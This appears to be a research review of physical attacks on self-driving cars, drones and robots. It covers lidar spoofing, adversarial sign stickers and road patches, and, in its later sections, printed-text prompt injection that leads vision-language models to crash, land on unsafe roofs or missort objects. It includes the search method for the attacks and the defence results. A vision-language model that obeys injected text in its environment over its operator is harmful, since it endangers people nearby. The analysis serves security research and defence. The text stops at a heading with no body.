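They also tested a lidar with pulse fingerprinting, which varies the gap between pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own echoes. At 60 km/h and more than 50 metres away, the detector always missed the pedestrian during the attack and always found them without it. The attack seemed to have no effect at 20 to 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian 50% of the time during the attack and 51% of the time without it.

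More elaborate fingerprints would make the attack harder, but Sato and colleagues point out that such fingerprints need more laser power, which may harm people's eyes. Using longer passwords on a company's servers poses no such physical risk.

The team then attacked a vehicle driving itself with the open-source system Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. When the team jammed its lidar, it drove into the dummy. In a separate test they projected a false wall, and the vehicle stopped and stayed there. Autoware detected obstacles with a fixed rule that groups nearby points, so the crash did not depend on a trained detector. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the third view, though the vehicle hit the dummy at only 5 km/h. The team chose that speed to avoid damaging the test site, and the site's limits also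 kept them from testing a self-driving vehicle at high speed.

Lidar spoofing can also mislead a car about its position. Miller and Valasek had dismissed GPS spoofing because driverless cars find their position with lidar and a detailed map. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked the step that matches the lidar's points to the map. In tests on real ground vehicles, they caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three of the popular matching methods they tried. Relying on lidar and a map is therefore a good defence against GPS spoofing only if the lidar is not being spoofed as well.

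Newer lidars make some of these attacks much harder. The false wall worked only because the lidar fired in a predictable pattern. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes another attack on map matching, acknowledges that lidars with randomised timing are an effective defence against injected points. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and found that placing a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. They think an attacker would do better to create a false moving vehicle further away, which the car's prediction stage might project into the car's path.

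Jamming has proved harder to stop. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* notes that adaptive attackers can still defeat timing fingerprints, and proposes a chip that changes its pulses unpredictably with every shot. Even that may not help against a mirror, which returns the lidar's own light, so a check on the pulse's source should find nothing wrong. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used plain mirrors to add objects to a lidar's view and to hide real ones, and the false readings caused dangerous driving decisions in Autoware.

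### Stopping a car without deceiving it

Some people have stopped these machines without special equipment. Anderson and Shumailov list incidents in California and Arizona in which angry residents blocked self-driving cars, slashed their tyres or threw rocks at them. People have also tipped over delivery robots, thrown tarpaulins over security robots and smeared sauce on their sensors. Their paper relies on press reports, which are reasonable evidence that these incidents happened but not of how often such things happen.

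Smearing sauce on a camera is a crude form of jamming. A person who stands in front of a robotaxi is taking advantage of a safety rule that nobody would want to remove. This isn't deception, because the car correctly detects a person and stops as it should. People can block a bus in the same way, but the driver can argue with them, call for help or judge that it is safe to edge past.

This complicates Anderson and Shumailov's own advice. They think detecting an attack on a trained model is much easier than building a model that resists one, so a car that notices something wrong should sound an alarm and stop safely. But if the attacker wants a traffic jam, stopping the cars helps the attack succeed. They acknowledge the problem, and suggest that someone could flood an area with misleading inputs to force every machine there into its cautious mode. They also worry that during a period of international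 tension, an enemy could use jamming or GPS spoofing to fill a country's streets with stationary robotaxis.

### The objection from industrial control

Computers in factories, power stations and chemical plants have acted on sensor readings for decades. A false pressure reading can make a controller open the wrong valve, which can kill people. Armies also jammed radar long before cars used it. Research on sensor security also has precedents. *Protecting Analog Sensor Security*, a University of Cambridge talk abstract, says the subject builds on classic work on fault injection and side channels. Fault injection means physically disturbing a circuit to cause errors, and side channels are physical by-products, such as power use, that reveal what a circuit is doing.

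The objection refutes the claim that self-driving cars created this problem. It is less damaging to the third view as its supporters usually put it, because they contrast cars with office computers and would readily group a chemical plant with cars. Miller and Valasek also took industrial control systems as a model for protecting driverless cars, so the first and third camps disagree less on this point than they seem to.

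The argument from harm has a separate weakness. It shows that an attack on a car is more serious than an attack on a spreadsheet, but not that spoofing a sensor differs in kind from breaking into the software. Miller and Valasek disabled a Jeep's brakes by exploiting ordinary programming mistakes, and that car could injure a pedestrian as badly as one with a jammed lidar. The risk of harm is therefore a reason to spend more on security of every kind.

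The point about trusting physics is stronger. Someone can jam a lidar without gaining access to the computer, so the car may drive into an obstacle even though its passwords, signatures and software updates all work. Engineers can respond by comparing several sensors or checking whether a reading is physically possible, and industrial engineers already know how to do both.

Cars and robots add to the industrial problem because of where they work. A chemical plant can fence off its sensors and keep trained operators on site, but a robotaxi's sensors have to be exposed to everyone on the street. At Level 4, there is also no driver to notice that the lidar has missed a pedestrian.

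## Does fooling the model make the vehicle do something dangerous?

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues fooled a classifier in most frames of a video by putting stickers on a stop sign, but the classifier wasn't driving the car. The attack succeeded at the model level, meaning that it made a trained model give a wrong answer. An attack succeeds at the system level when it makes the whole vehicle do something wrong, such as driving through the junction without stopping. Many attacks that reliably fool a model have no effect on the vehicle, while a few have made simulated or real cars crash.

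### Why one missed frame may not matter

A car's camera takes many pictures, or frames, a second, so a car that misses a stop sign in one of them has several ways to recover. Driving software usually includes a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues explain in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) that a tracker starts a record of an object after it is detected in several frames in a row, and deletes the record after several missed detections in a row. Until the record is deleted, the car treats the sign as still there.

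Baidu's Apollo starts a record of an object after detecting it in four frames and deletes the record after six misses. The team also tried a research design that waits for 40 misses. At 20 frames a second, 40 misses take two seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 22 metres.

Some production cars store a sign's location until they have driven past it. A detailed map may list the sign, and lidar or radar may pick up an obstacle that the camera misses. The effect of a mistake on the planner also depends on when it happens. The car doesn't need to act while the sign is still far away, and a correct reading comes too late to help once the car is too close to stop.

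Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, and brakes at 3.5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate:

11.2² ÷ (2 × 3.5) ≈ 18 metres

If the camera can read the sign from 60 metres away, the car has 42 metres, or about 3.8 seconds, in which to notice it. At 20 frames a second, the camera takes about 75 pictures in that time. Suppose also that one correct reading is enough to make the car stop, and that each frame is a separate gamble, like a coin toss. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames has to win 75 gambles in a row:

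0.9⁷⁵ ≈ 0.00037, or about once in 2,700 approaches

An attack that hides the sign in 99% of frames does far better:

0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.47, or about 47% of approaches

These results depend heavily on assuming that one reading is enough. If the tracker requires four sightings in a row, as Apollo's does, a car that detects the sign in only 10% of frames has less than a 1% chance of ever starting a record. An attack that works once in 2,700 approaches when one reading is enough works more than 99% of the time under this rule. Engineers have a good reason to require several sightings, since a car that braked for every false detection would also be dangerous, but the requirement makes it easier for an attacker to hide a sign.

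The coin-toss assumption is also wrong. At 25 mph the car moves only 56 centimetres between frames, so the angle, the light and the size of the sign hardly change. If the stickers fool the detector in one frame, they will probably fool it in the next. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames on average might work perfectly in sunshine and fail under cloud, in which case the car would miss the sign on most sunny approaches. Or it might work at every distance except between 20 and 25 metres, and the car would stop every time. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers have to test the whole system to find out what the car would do.

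### Stop signs in a simulator

For years, few researchers tested whether fooling the model affected the whole driving system. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers describing 63 attacks and defences. Only 16 of the 63, about 25%, involved any test of the whole driving system. For attacks on camera object detection, the most popular subject, the figure was 7.4%. In comparable reviews of research on drones and speech recognition, nearly every attack had a system-level test.

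This is partly because a research vehicle can cost $250,000 and many attacks are meant to crash it. Researchers also have no agreed measure of a successful attack. Curran and colleagues note that some count any misclassification while others count getting past a popular defence, which makes it impossible to compare the effects of new attacks.

Shen and colleagues then used a driving simulator to test three well-known attacks that hide stop signs from a car's detector, at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph and in nine combinations of weather and light. All three fooled the detector about as well as their inventors had reported. Two of them, including a version of Eykholt's stickers, never made the car cross the stop line. The third did so only at 10 mph.

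The tracker was the main reason. The attacks worked best at close range, after the car had recorded the sign. At 10 mph, the car was close to the sign long enough for the tracker to delete the record before the car had to brake.

The following year, Wang, Luo and colleagues used real-world measurements in a simulation. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them beside a road from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They ran four detectors on the footage and measured how often each one detected the sign at each distance. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and the software deleted some of its detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The car used planning software from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

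None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a single violation in ten runs at each speed, although the best one had a model-level success rate of 71.2%. That was the version of Eykholt's stickers, tested on an old detector called YOLO v2. The team's measurements show how often the detector found the sign with and without the stickers:

| Distance from the sign | Plain sign detected | Sign with stickers detected |
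|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The attack's 71.2% success rate mostly reflects the detector's weakness. Beyond 20 metres, the detector couldn't find even the plain sign, but the success rate counts those distances as near-perfect results for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the sign with stickers slightly more often than the plain one. The stickers made the sign harder to detect only within 10 metres, where a car at 25 mph may already be too close to stop.

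The result of zero violations also depended on how hard the car braked. The team assumed a braking distance of about 15 metres from 30 mph, which implies hard braking at about 6 m/s². In a separate test of one of the published attacks at 35 mph, they varied the braking rate and the tracker's settings. The attack still caused no violations at 6 m/s², but at a gentler 3.4 m/s² the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from further away, where this attack was strongest.

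Wang, Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to design better attacks. A sign looks small for most of a car's approach and grows quickly only at the end, but earlier designers had given every apparent size equal weight. The team instead weighted each size by how often a moving car's camera would record it, and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop or could not yet see the sign. Across six combinations of speed and detector, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average.

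This is the paper's most important result because it shows that the earlier failures came partly from pursuing the wrong goal. The designers searched for attacks that would fool a detector, without accounting for which frames would determine whether the car stopped.

However, the simulator treated frames at similar distances independently, deleting detections at random at the rate measured for each 5-metre stretch. Real misses would probably come in longer runs, which cause a tracker to lose an object, so the test may have underestimated some attacks.

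The team also tested a printed T-shirt pattern that other researchers had designed to hide a pedestrian, placing it digitally on real footage and feeding the resulting detection rates into the simulator. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the team's redesigned version raised this to 82%. So a published attack caused simulated crashes even without the redesign, though it targeted the detection of pedestrians rather than signs.

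All these cars used modular software with a separate tracker. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that companies used end-to-end networks only for demonstrations, but Tesla put one on the road two years later. An end-to-end network may learn to retain information about a sign for a few seconds, but it may not have a setting that engineers can check to see when it discards that information. The results for trackers may not apply to such a network.

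### Production cars that remember signs

A commercial car might resist attacks better or worse than a research model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car's perception system in real driving conditions, though the sample was only one car.

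For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from leading brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. Under an agreement with the makers, they did not reveal which result belonged to which car. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs.

The team tested three published attacks for hiding signs. They didn't know what networks the cars used, so they designed each attack against two public detectors and then tested the printed patterns against the cars. They ran each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in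 the original papers when attacks were moved from one model to another.

An attack counted as a success if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. This is closer to real driving than checking for a wrong label, but it tests only the display, not the brakes. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, since it counts the total sales of five brands and the team tested one car model from each of four brands.

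The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To check, they displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute, even when it had been displayed for only one second. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

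If a car remembers a sign after one brief sighting, an attacker who wants to hide it has to succeed throughout the approach. Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and multiply the success rates:

hiding succeeds = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Here f₁ is the share of frames in which the attack works in the first stretch, f₂ is the share in the second, and so on. The number of stretches, m, is d ÷ (v × t), where d is the distance at which the car normally detects the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to memorise a sign. The braking example above used the same formula, with each frame as a stretch.

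An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once:

false sign succeeds = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack works half the time in each of five stretches of the approach, hiding a sign succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and showing a false one succeeds in 96.9%. Because the car remembers signs it has detected, it is less likely to miss a real sign but easier to deceive with a fake one.

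When the team applied the formula to tests in which the attacker knew the detector, the success rate of Eykholt's stickers fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. But another attack's success rate fell only from 87.1% to 45.1%, so memory is not a complete defence against an attacker who knows the detector.

The tests on the cars support the memory explanation less than the formula does. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks the team tried on it, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. A simpler explanation for most of the 28 failures is that patterns designed for public detectors did not work on the makers' own networks. The low speed also made hiding attacks harder, because they had to work for much longer. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than five seconds at 25 mph.

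A newer attack, described in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertising or street art but that cars recognize as traffic signs. On a sunny afternoon, the team drove production cars from two leading brands past the pictures. In 97% of runs, the cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. The team moved each car away between runs to clear its memory, so that one success could not cause the next.

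They judged these runs by the dashboard too, and looked for dangerous driving only in a simulator. In all ten runs, the simulated car stopped for a new picture that it mistook for a stop sign. It never stopped for the older attacks, which it detected only at short range, too late to affect its decision. In a separate physical test with a public detector, the new picture worked from as far as 30 metres away, and one of the older ones only from about 15 metres. A false sign therefore has to be detected early enough to affect the car's decision, as well as at least once, and the formula leaves out this timing.

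People were harder to fool than the cars. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the picture contained a real sign. A driver in a Level 2 car would probably notice that there was no stop sign. But if the car had already braked on a fast road, the driver behind might have little time to react.

### Steering a car out of its lane

Keeping to a lane differs from stopping at a sign because the car continuously acts on what its camera sees, and each frame depends more on how the car responded to the previous one. If an attack makes the car steer slightly left, the camera takes the next frame from further left, and the attack has to work from there too.

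Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, calculated that fooling the model on one frame would move a car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph, because the car limits how fast the steering can turn. To leave its lane on a highway, the car has to drift 73.5 centimetres. It has to do so in less than 2.5 seconds, because a human is supposed to be supervising and drivers take that long on average to react to a hazard.

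The team's attack was a large road patch covered in what looked like ordinary dirt. It left the real lane markings visible and unchanged, whereas Keen Security Lab's stickers had created a false line on a road without lines. While searching for a pattern, the researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict how each steering error would change the next camera frame.

When the patch was added to 80 scenarios from recordings of real driving, OpenPilot steered out of its lane in at least 97.5% of them, in 0.9 seconds or less on average. In a simulator test of the patch, a car running OpenPilot hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 different starting positions.

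The last test used a real Toyota Camry fitted with OpenPilot, on a dead-end road at about 28 mph. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Toyota's automatic emergency braking never activated. The collision warning sounded in five of the runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, which is too late for most drivers to react. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had fooled.

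However, the researchers did not put a patch on that road. They fed the errors from the simulation into the car's software in place of the lane detector's output. They had confirmed separately, in a miniature scene under 12 lighting conditions, that a printed patch could fool the detector. They therefore tested each part of the attack, but never all of it together. The Camry test is strong evidence that the car's other safety features would not correct a sustained lane error, and weaker evidence that a real patch on a real road would produce one. They also tested only OpenPilot, whose code is public. Attackers targeting a closed system would first have to work out how it detected lanes.

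The patch succeeded where the early sign attacks failed partly because a lane-keeping system has to follow the road as it bends, so it cannot ignore new images for long. A tracker, by contrast, can keep a stop sign in memory through several seconds of missed detections. This car also had nothing else checking where the lane was.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

A second type of sensor or a detailed map could provide such a check. Sato, Shen and colleagues say that lidar can detect lane markings by their reflections, and that a car could compare its camera's view with the map. When they wrote, lidar and detailed maps were common in Level 4 cars but generally absent from production Level 2 cars. They warn that the map comparison could raise false alarms, because the estimate of the car's position on the map may be slightly off.

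Attackers have responded by targeting the combination of sensors. Shen and colleagues' list of attacks tested in simulation includes *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, a 2021 paper on physical attacks against perception that combines the two sensors, and a 2020 study of GPS spoofing against a system that works out its position from several sensors. They class the GPS attack with those that can push a car out of its lane. Miller and Valasek had dismissed GPS spoofing, but false GPS data can still affect the result if the software blends GPS with its other sources.

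A conventional break-in can defeat both sensors more directly. Curran and colleagues report that the firmware attack on Apollo worked even when the software combined camera and lidar data, and that the intruder could also cause accidents by recording sensor data and replaying it later. Comparing two sensors does not help much if someone can alter the data from both first.

There is also some evidence that defences can work. One defence in Shen and colleagues' review compares the objects detected by lidar with those detected by a pair of cameras. It still caught attacks when its designers attacked both kinds of sensor at once, but it could not process data as fast as the sensors delivered it, so it was too slow for a moving car.

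The review cites only three papers that ran system-level tests on real vehicles, compared with eight that used simulation. One of the three tested an attack on lane detection in a car whose software controlled only the steering. The other two, on brief "phantom" objects and on radar, used vehicles whose software controlled the steering, throttle and brakes.

### Miller and Valasek's claim about Level 4 cars

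In 2018 Miller and Valasek said that tricks with signs would not work on Level 4 cars, because such cars have detailed maps and several types of sensor. Later evidence mostly supports them for permanent stop signs on mapped streets. Early attacks failed in simulation even against cars that relied on a tracker, and a map that lists the sign would stop many of the redesigned attacks. None of the studies described here tried a sign attack on a commercial Level 4 car. The attacks that succeeded on production cars all involved driver assistance.

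Maps do not show pedestrians, however, so a car whose camera misses one has to rely on lidar or radar. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues have since hidden a pedestrian from a lidar on a moving car. A driverless car also cannot ignore a sign just because it is missing from the map, since road crews put up temporary ones. False signs have been the most effective type of attack on recent production cars.

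Miller and Valasek were also right that an attacker would have to beat more than one safeguard, but nobody has measured how much harder that is on a working robotaxi. Most of the relevant experiments are simulations, and many come from one group. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote the 2022 review, both studies led by Wang, the dirty-road paper and the 2025 work on false signs. The group has published results that favour the cars as well as the attackers, which is a reason to trust it, but other teams have not yet repeated most of these tests. Miller and Valasek's claim is a reasonable prediction about fixed signs, but it has not yet been tested for the other things a driverless car has to see.

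## Do machines that read and follow language change the answer?

Most attacks described so far either break into a machine's software or make it misperceive something. A printed sentence can change what a machine does without doing either. Some newer cars, drones and robots contain a vision-language model, which can read words as well as recognise road signs. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which a language model follows text in its input as if its operator had written it. Prompt injection is well known in chatbots, where the attacker supplies the text digitally, but on a street the attacker could hold the text up to the camera.

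### Where the language model sits

Engineers add these models to help with situations that a machine's training data rarely covers. Waymo, which trained its vision-language model using Google's Gemini, gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. The car has to interpret the gestures in light of the whole scene.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) describes several ways to connect such a model to a car. Usually the model makes the high-level decisions and a conventional controller carries them out. In one research system, for example, the model sets the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. A vision-language-action model instead produces the movements itself, an approach that began with robot arms. *VLM-CASE* finds that none of these designs has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

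The Chinese carmaker XPeng is already selling the more ambitious kind. Monika reported in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* that its chief executive had promised customers would get a vision-language-action model in March 2026. S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* reports that XPeng has also built a robotaxi around the model and plans pilot operations this year.

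### One input for signs and instructions

A vision-language model produces its answer in roughly this way:

y = f_L( f_V(I), f_T(p) )

- p is the operator's written prompt, such as a request to choose a safe action.
- f_T turns the prompt into a list of numbers.
- I is the camera image, and f_V turns it into numbers of the same kind.
- f_L is the language model, which combines both lists and produces the answer y.

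The model f_L processes the operator's instructions, which arrive in the prompt p, together with any stranger's sign that appears in the image I. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that the image data doesn't record who put up a sign or whether they had the authority to.

Written words can also outweigh an object's appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts how researchers stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP, an early model that matched images with text, identified them as whatever was written on the labels. In a later test of 99 vision-language models, misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

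### A search for words and colours

Those labels changed the name a model gave an object, while Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tried to change what a machine would do. CHAI is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical machine. Their attacker can display a sign, knows the prompt the model's operator uses and can send the model test questions, but can't touch the vehicle or see inside the model.

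Holding up any sign is not enough. In one test, a driving model looked at a picture of pedestrians on a crossing and correctly chose to stop, despite a sign telling it to go ahead. When the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the wording, the model chose to go. The team therefore searched for the sign design π that would

maximise Σ 1[ f( p, g(I_i, π) ) = y_i* ]

Here g adds the sign to picture I_i, f is the whole model, and y_i* is the answer the attacker wants for that picture. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of pictures on which the sign works. Using many pictures matters because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see.

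There are too many possible phrases to test them all, so the search has two stages. In the first, a second language model suggests short commands. The researchers add each one to the pictures in plain, high-contrast colours and tell the second model how well it worked so that it can suggest better ones. This produces at most ten phrases. In the second stage, a program tries random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful, and focuses its next attempts on similar ones.

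The wording generally mattered more than the colours. In the drone-landing test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a poorly chosen phrase in the best colours worked 6.3% of the time, while phrases from the list in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time. The full search worked 72.8% of the time.

### Drones, driving photographs and a small car

The team tested three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded roof. In the second, the tracking system CloudTrack was searching for a particular police car, and the attacker put a false label on a civilian car. The third used DriveLM, a research system that asks a model questions about pictures from six cameras and then picks a driving action.

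The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer for pictures the team had not used to design the signs. InternVL2.5 is a smaller model that can run on a vehicle's own computer.

| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

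The driving attack on GPT-4o succeeded 81.8% of the time on the pictures used to design it. For drone landing, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives a success rate of 68.1%, which many press reports repeated, but the paper's current results table gives the 72.8% mentioned above.

Burbano and colleagues think the signs worked better on GPT-4o because it is better at recognising text. If so, improving a machine's ability to read could make it easier to hijack. The InternVL2.5 results are harder to interpret because that model is too unreliable to drive a car even without an attack. In the driving task, it gave the attacker's answer for a third of the pictures with no attack, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

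These figures come from answers to still pictures. The team also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where each decision affected what the drone's camera showed next. One roof was clear and the other was covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof until the team put a sign on the other one declaring it safe. It then landed in the debris in 92% of runs.

For a physical test, the team parked one small robotic car in front of another in a university corridor. GPT-4o produced a command to move the second car forward in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the parked car, and 92.5% with the sign off to one side. The corresponding rates for InternVL2.5 were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one example, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. The team calculated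 these percentages from photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so they measure how often the models gave dangerous commands, not how often the cars crashed.

For the driving task, the researchers digitally added signs to road photographs and used general-purpose models, with no lidar or map to check the signs against. They did not test a commercial robotaxi, so the driving result is a model-level success. The simulated landing is closer to a system-level success, though the drone had no other way to check the roof.

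*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops CHAI's assumption that the attacker knows what the user has asked the machine to do. It reports attack success rates above 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera, even when the distance and lighting varied.

### Notes on a table and patches on a robot

The attack doesn't always need an elaborate search. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They tested the same 20 notes on three models, in 5,670 trials that included a harmless note for comparison. The notes succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model received a photograph and returned a plan, which the arm did not carry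 out.

Notes that posed as official messages worked on all three models, whereas sign stickers designed for public detectors mostly failed on production cars. The stickers exploited the quirks of a particular network, but a sentence means much the same to any model that can read it.

Attacks succeeded more often when the robot had more detailed instructions. When the operator spelled out the full sorting rule instead of naming only the right basket, the attack success rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8% for GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% for Gemini. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. The models had therefore read the note correctly, so better perception would not have helped.

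The low result for Qwen complicates the idea that models that read text well are easy to attack. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) also found that vulnerability to text in images varies widely between models.

Models that output robot movements directly have a related weakness. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a visual patch after observing only the beginning of a robot's task. The patch significantly reduced the robot's success rate in simulation and on real hardware. This attack is closer to Eykholt's stickers than to a written command, because the patch disrupts the link between the words in the instruction and the object they refer to. Researchers have also got language-controlled robots to take harmful actions through clever wording alone.

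### An old flaw without its old cure

The Jeep's navigation software had a command injection flaw. The best-known flaw of that type is SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a carelessly written website may build a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the "name" box. If the visitor types SQL, the database runs it.

Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the database the query with a gap in it, and send the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats that text as a name even if it looks like a command.

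In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that it is dangerous to treat the two as the same sort of problem, as many security professionals do. A language model has no separate place for data. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from everything in its input, including both the operator's instructions and the stranger's sentence. Developers can train a model to give priority to the operator or mark some text as untrusted, but they are then trying to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI made a similar admission the same month.

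David C's article still offers support for the view that prompt injection is a familiar flaw in a new place. He traces SQL injection and buffer overflows to the same confusion between data and instructions, which makes the underlying mistake decades old. He also puts prompt injection in an established category called the confused deputy, in which an attacker tricks a program into using powers the attacker lacks. He recommends restricting what the program can do, keeping logs and looking for signs of an attack, all of which would suit many older systems too. SQL injection was itself common for years, peaking around 2010, before safer defaults made it rare.

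Those who see something new emphasize that the problem has no cure. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The first reading explains the cause convincingly, since a machine is again treating a stranger's data as an instruction. The second is stronger on repair, though David C is describing current models and says only that the problem may never be fully fixed. Prompt injection also does not fit well with Comiter's account of why trained models fail. He was concerned with models that misidentify things, whereas GPT-4o read the sign in the corridor correctly but wrongly treated it as an instruction.

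### Signs that a car has to obey

A self-driving car has to follow some of the instructions it finds in the street, whereas an assistant that summarises emails could, in principle, ignore every instruction in them. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign telling a vehicle to turn right. The correct response depends on the surroundings, because the same sign may be directing traffic around a roadblock, it may belong to a car park unrelated to the journey, or someone may have put it there to send the vehicle off a cliff.

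In tests of seven models, printed instructions often had little influence on the models' plans, even when they could read the text well. But models with better spatial perception were more likely to follow malicious signs than helpful ones. A defence that only made models pay less attention to signs would therefore reduce the influence of malicious signs but make models even more likely to ignore helpful ones.

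Checking who wrote a sign is also difficult. Burbano's group plans to look into authentication but argues that it suits closed settings, such as a smart speaker that obeys only the members of a household. Public streets have no fixed list of people whose instructions count. A car may have no record of a worker who is directing traffic around a hole in the road, but it should still follow the worker's directions.

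David C passes on a rule for office software that a model processing someone's material should have only that person's privileges. A version for cars might let an unverified sign make the car more cautious but never less. Any pedestrian can already stop a robotaxi by stepping in front of it, so a sign that did the same would give an attacker little extra power. The rule would have blocked the signs with instructions to drive on. But it would leave the car stuck when a road worker used a board to direct it past a broken red light, and pranksters could still use signs to cause a traffic jam.

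### How well the defences work

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on the sorting task. Warning the model in its prompt to disregard text in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. A two-stage verification step was 85% to 100% effective. Masking all text in the picture before the model received it was 100% effective, unsurprisingly, since the attack consists of text. The sorting task didn't require the robot to read anything, but a warehouse robot that has to read labels could not use this defence, nor could a car that has to read temporary road signs.

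Adding a warning to the prompt is easy, but a warning that helps one model may not help another. *EnvTrap* (2026) asked models to judge whether a proposed robot action was safe in a particular scene. Safety instructions helped some models, but smaller open models remained ineffective at the task.

Chang and colleagues measured how well defences block misleading signs and how many helpful ones they preserve. Six existing defences made the machines much less useful because they suppressed helpful signs as well. The team's own defence separates perception from decision-making and assesses whether a visual instruction is reliable before the machine acts on it. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. These are the best results among the defences described here, but the team was testing its own system, and its main test of physical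 tasks used only 100 combinations of scene and sign.

Even a 3% success rate may be too high against a determined attacker. If 3% of signs work and the attacker can test candidates on a copy of the system, finding a successful one takes about 33 attempts on average. CHAI automates this kind of search. By contrast, repeated attempts don't weaken the protection a parameterised query provides.

### Limits outside the model

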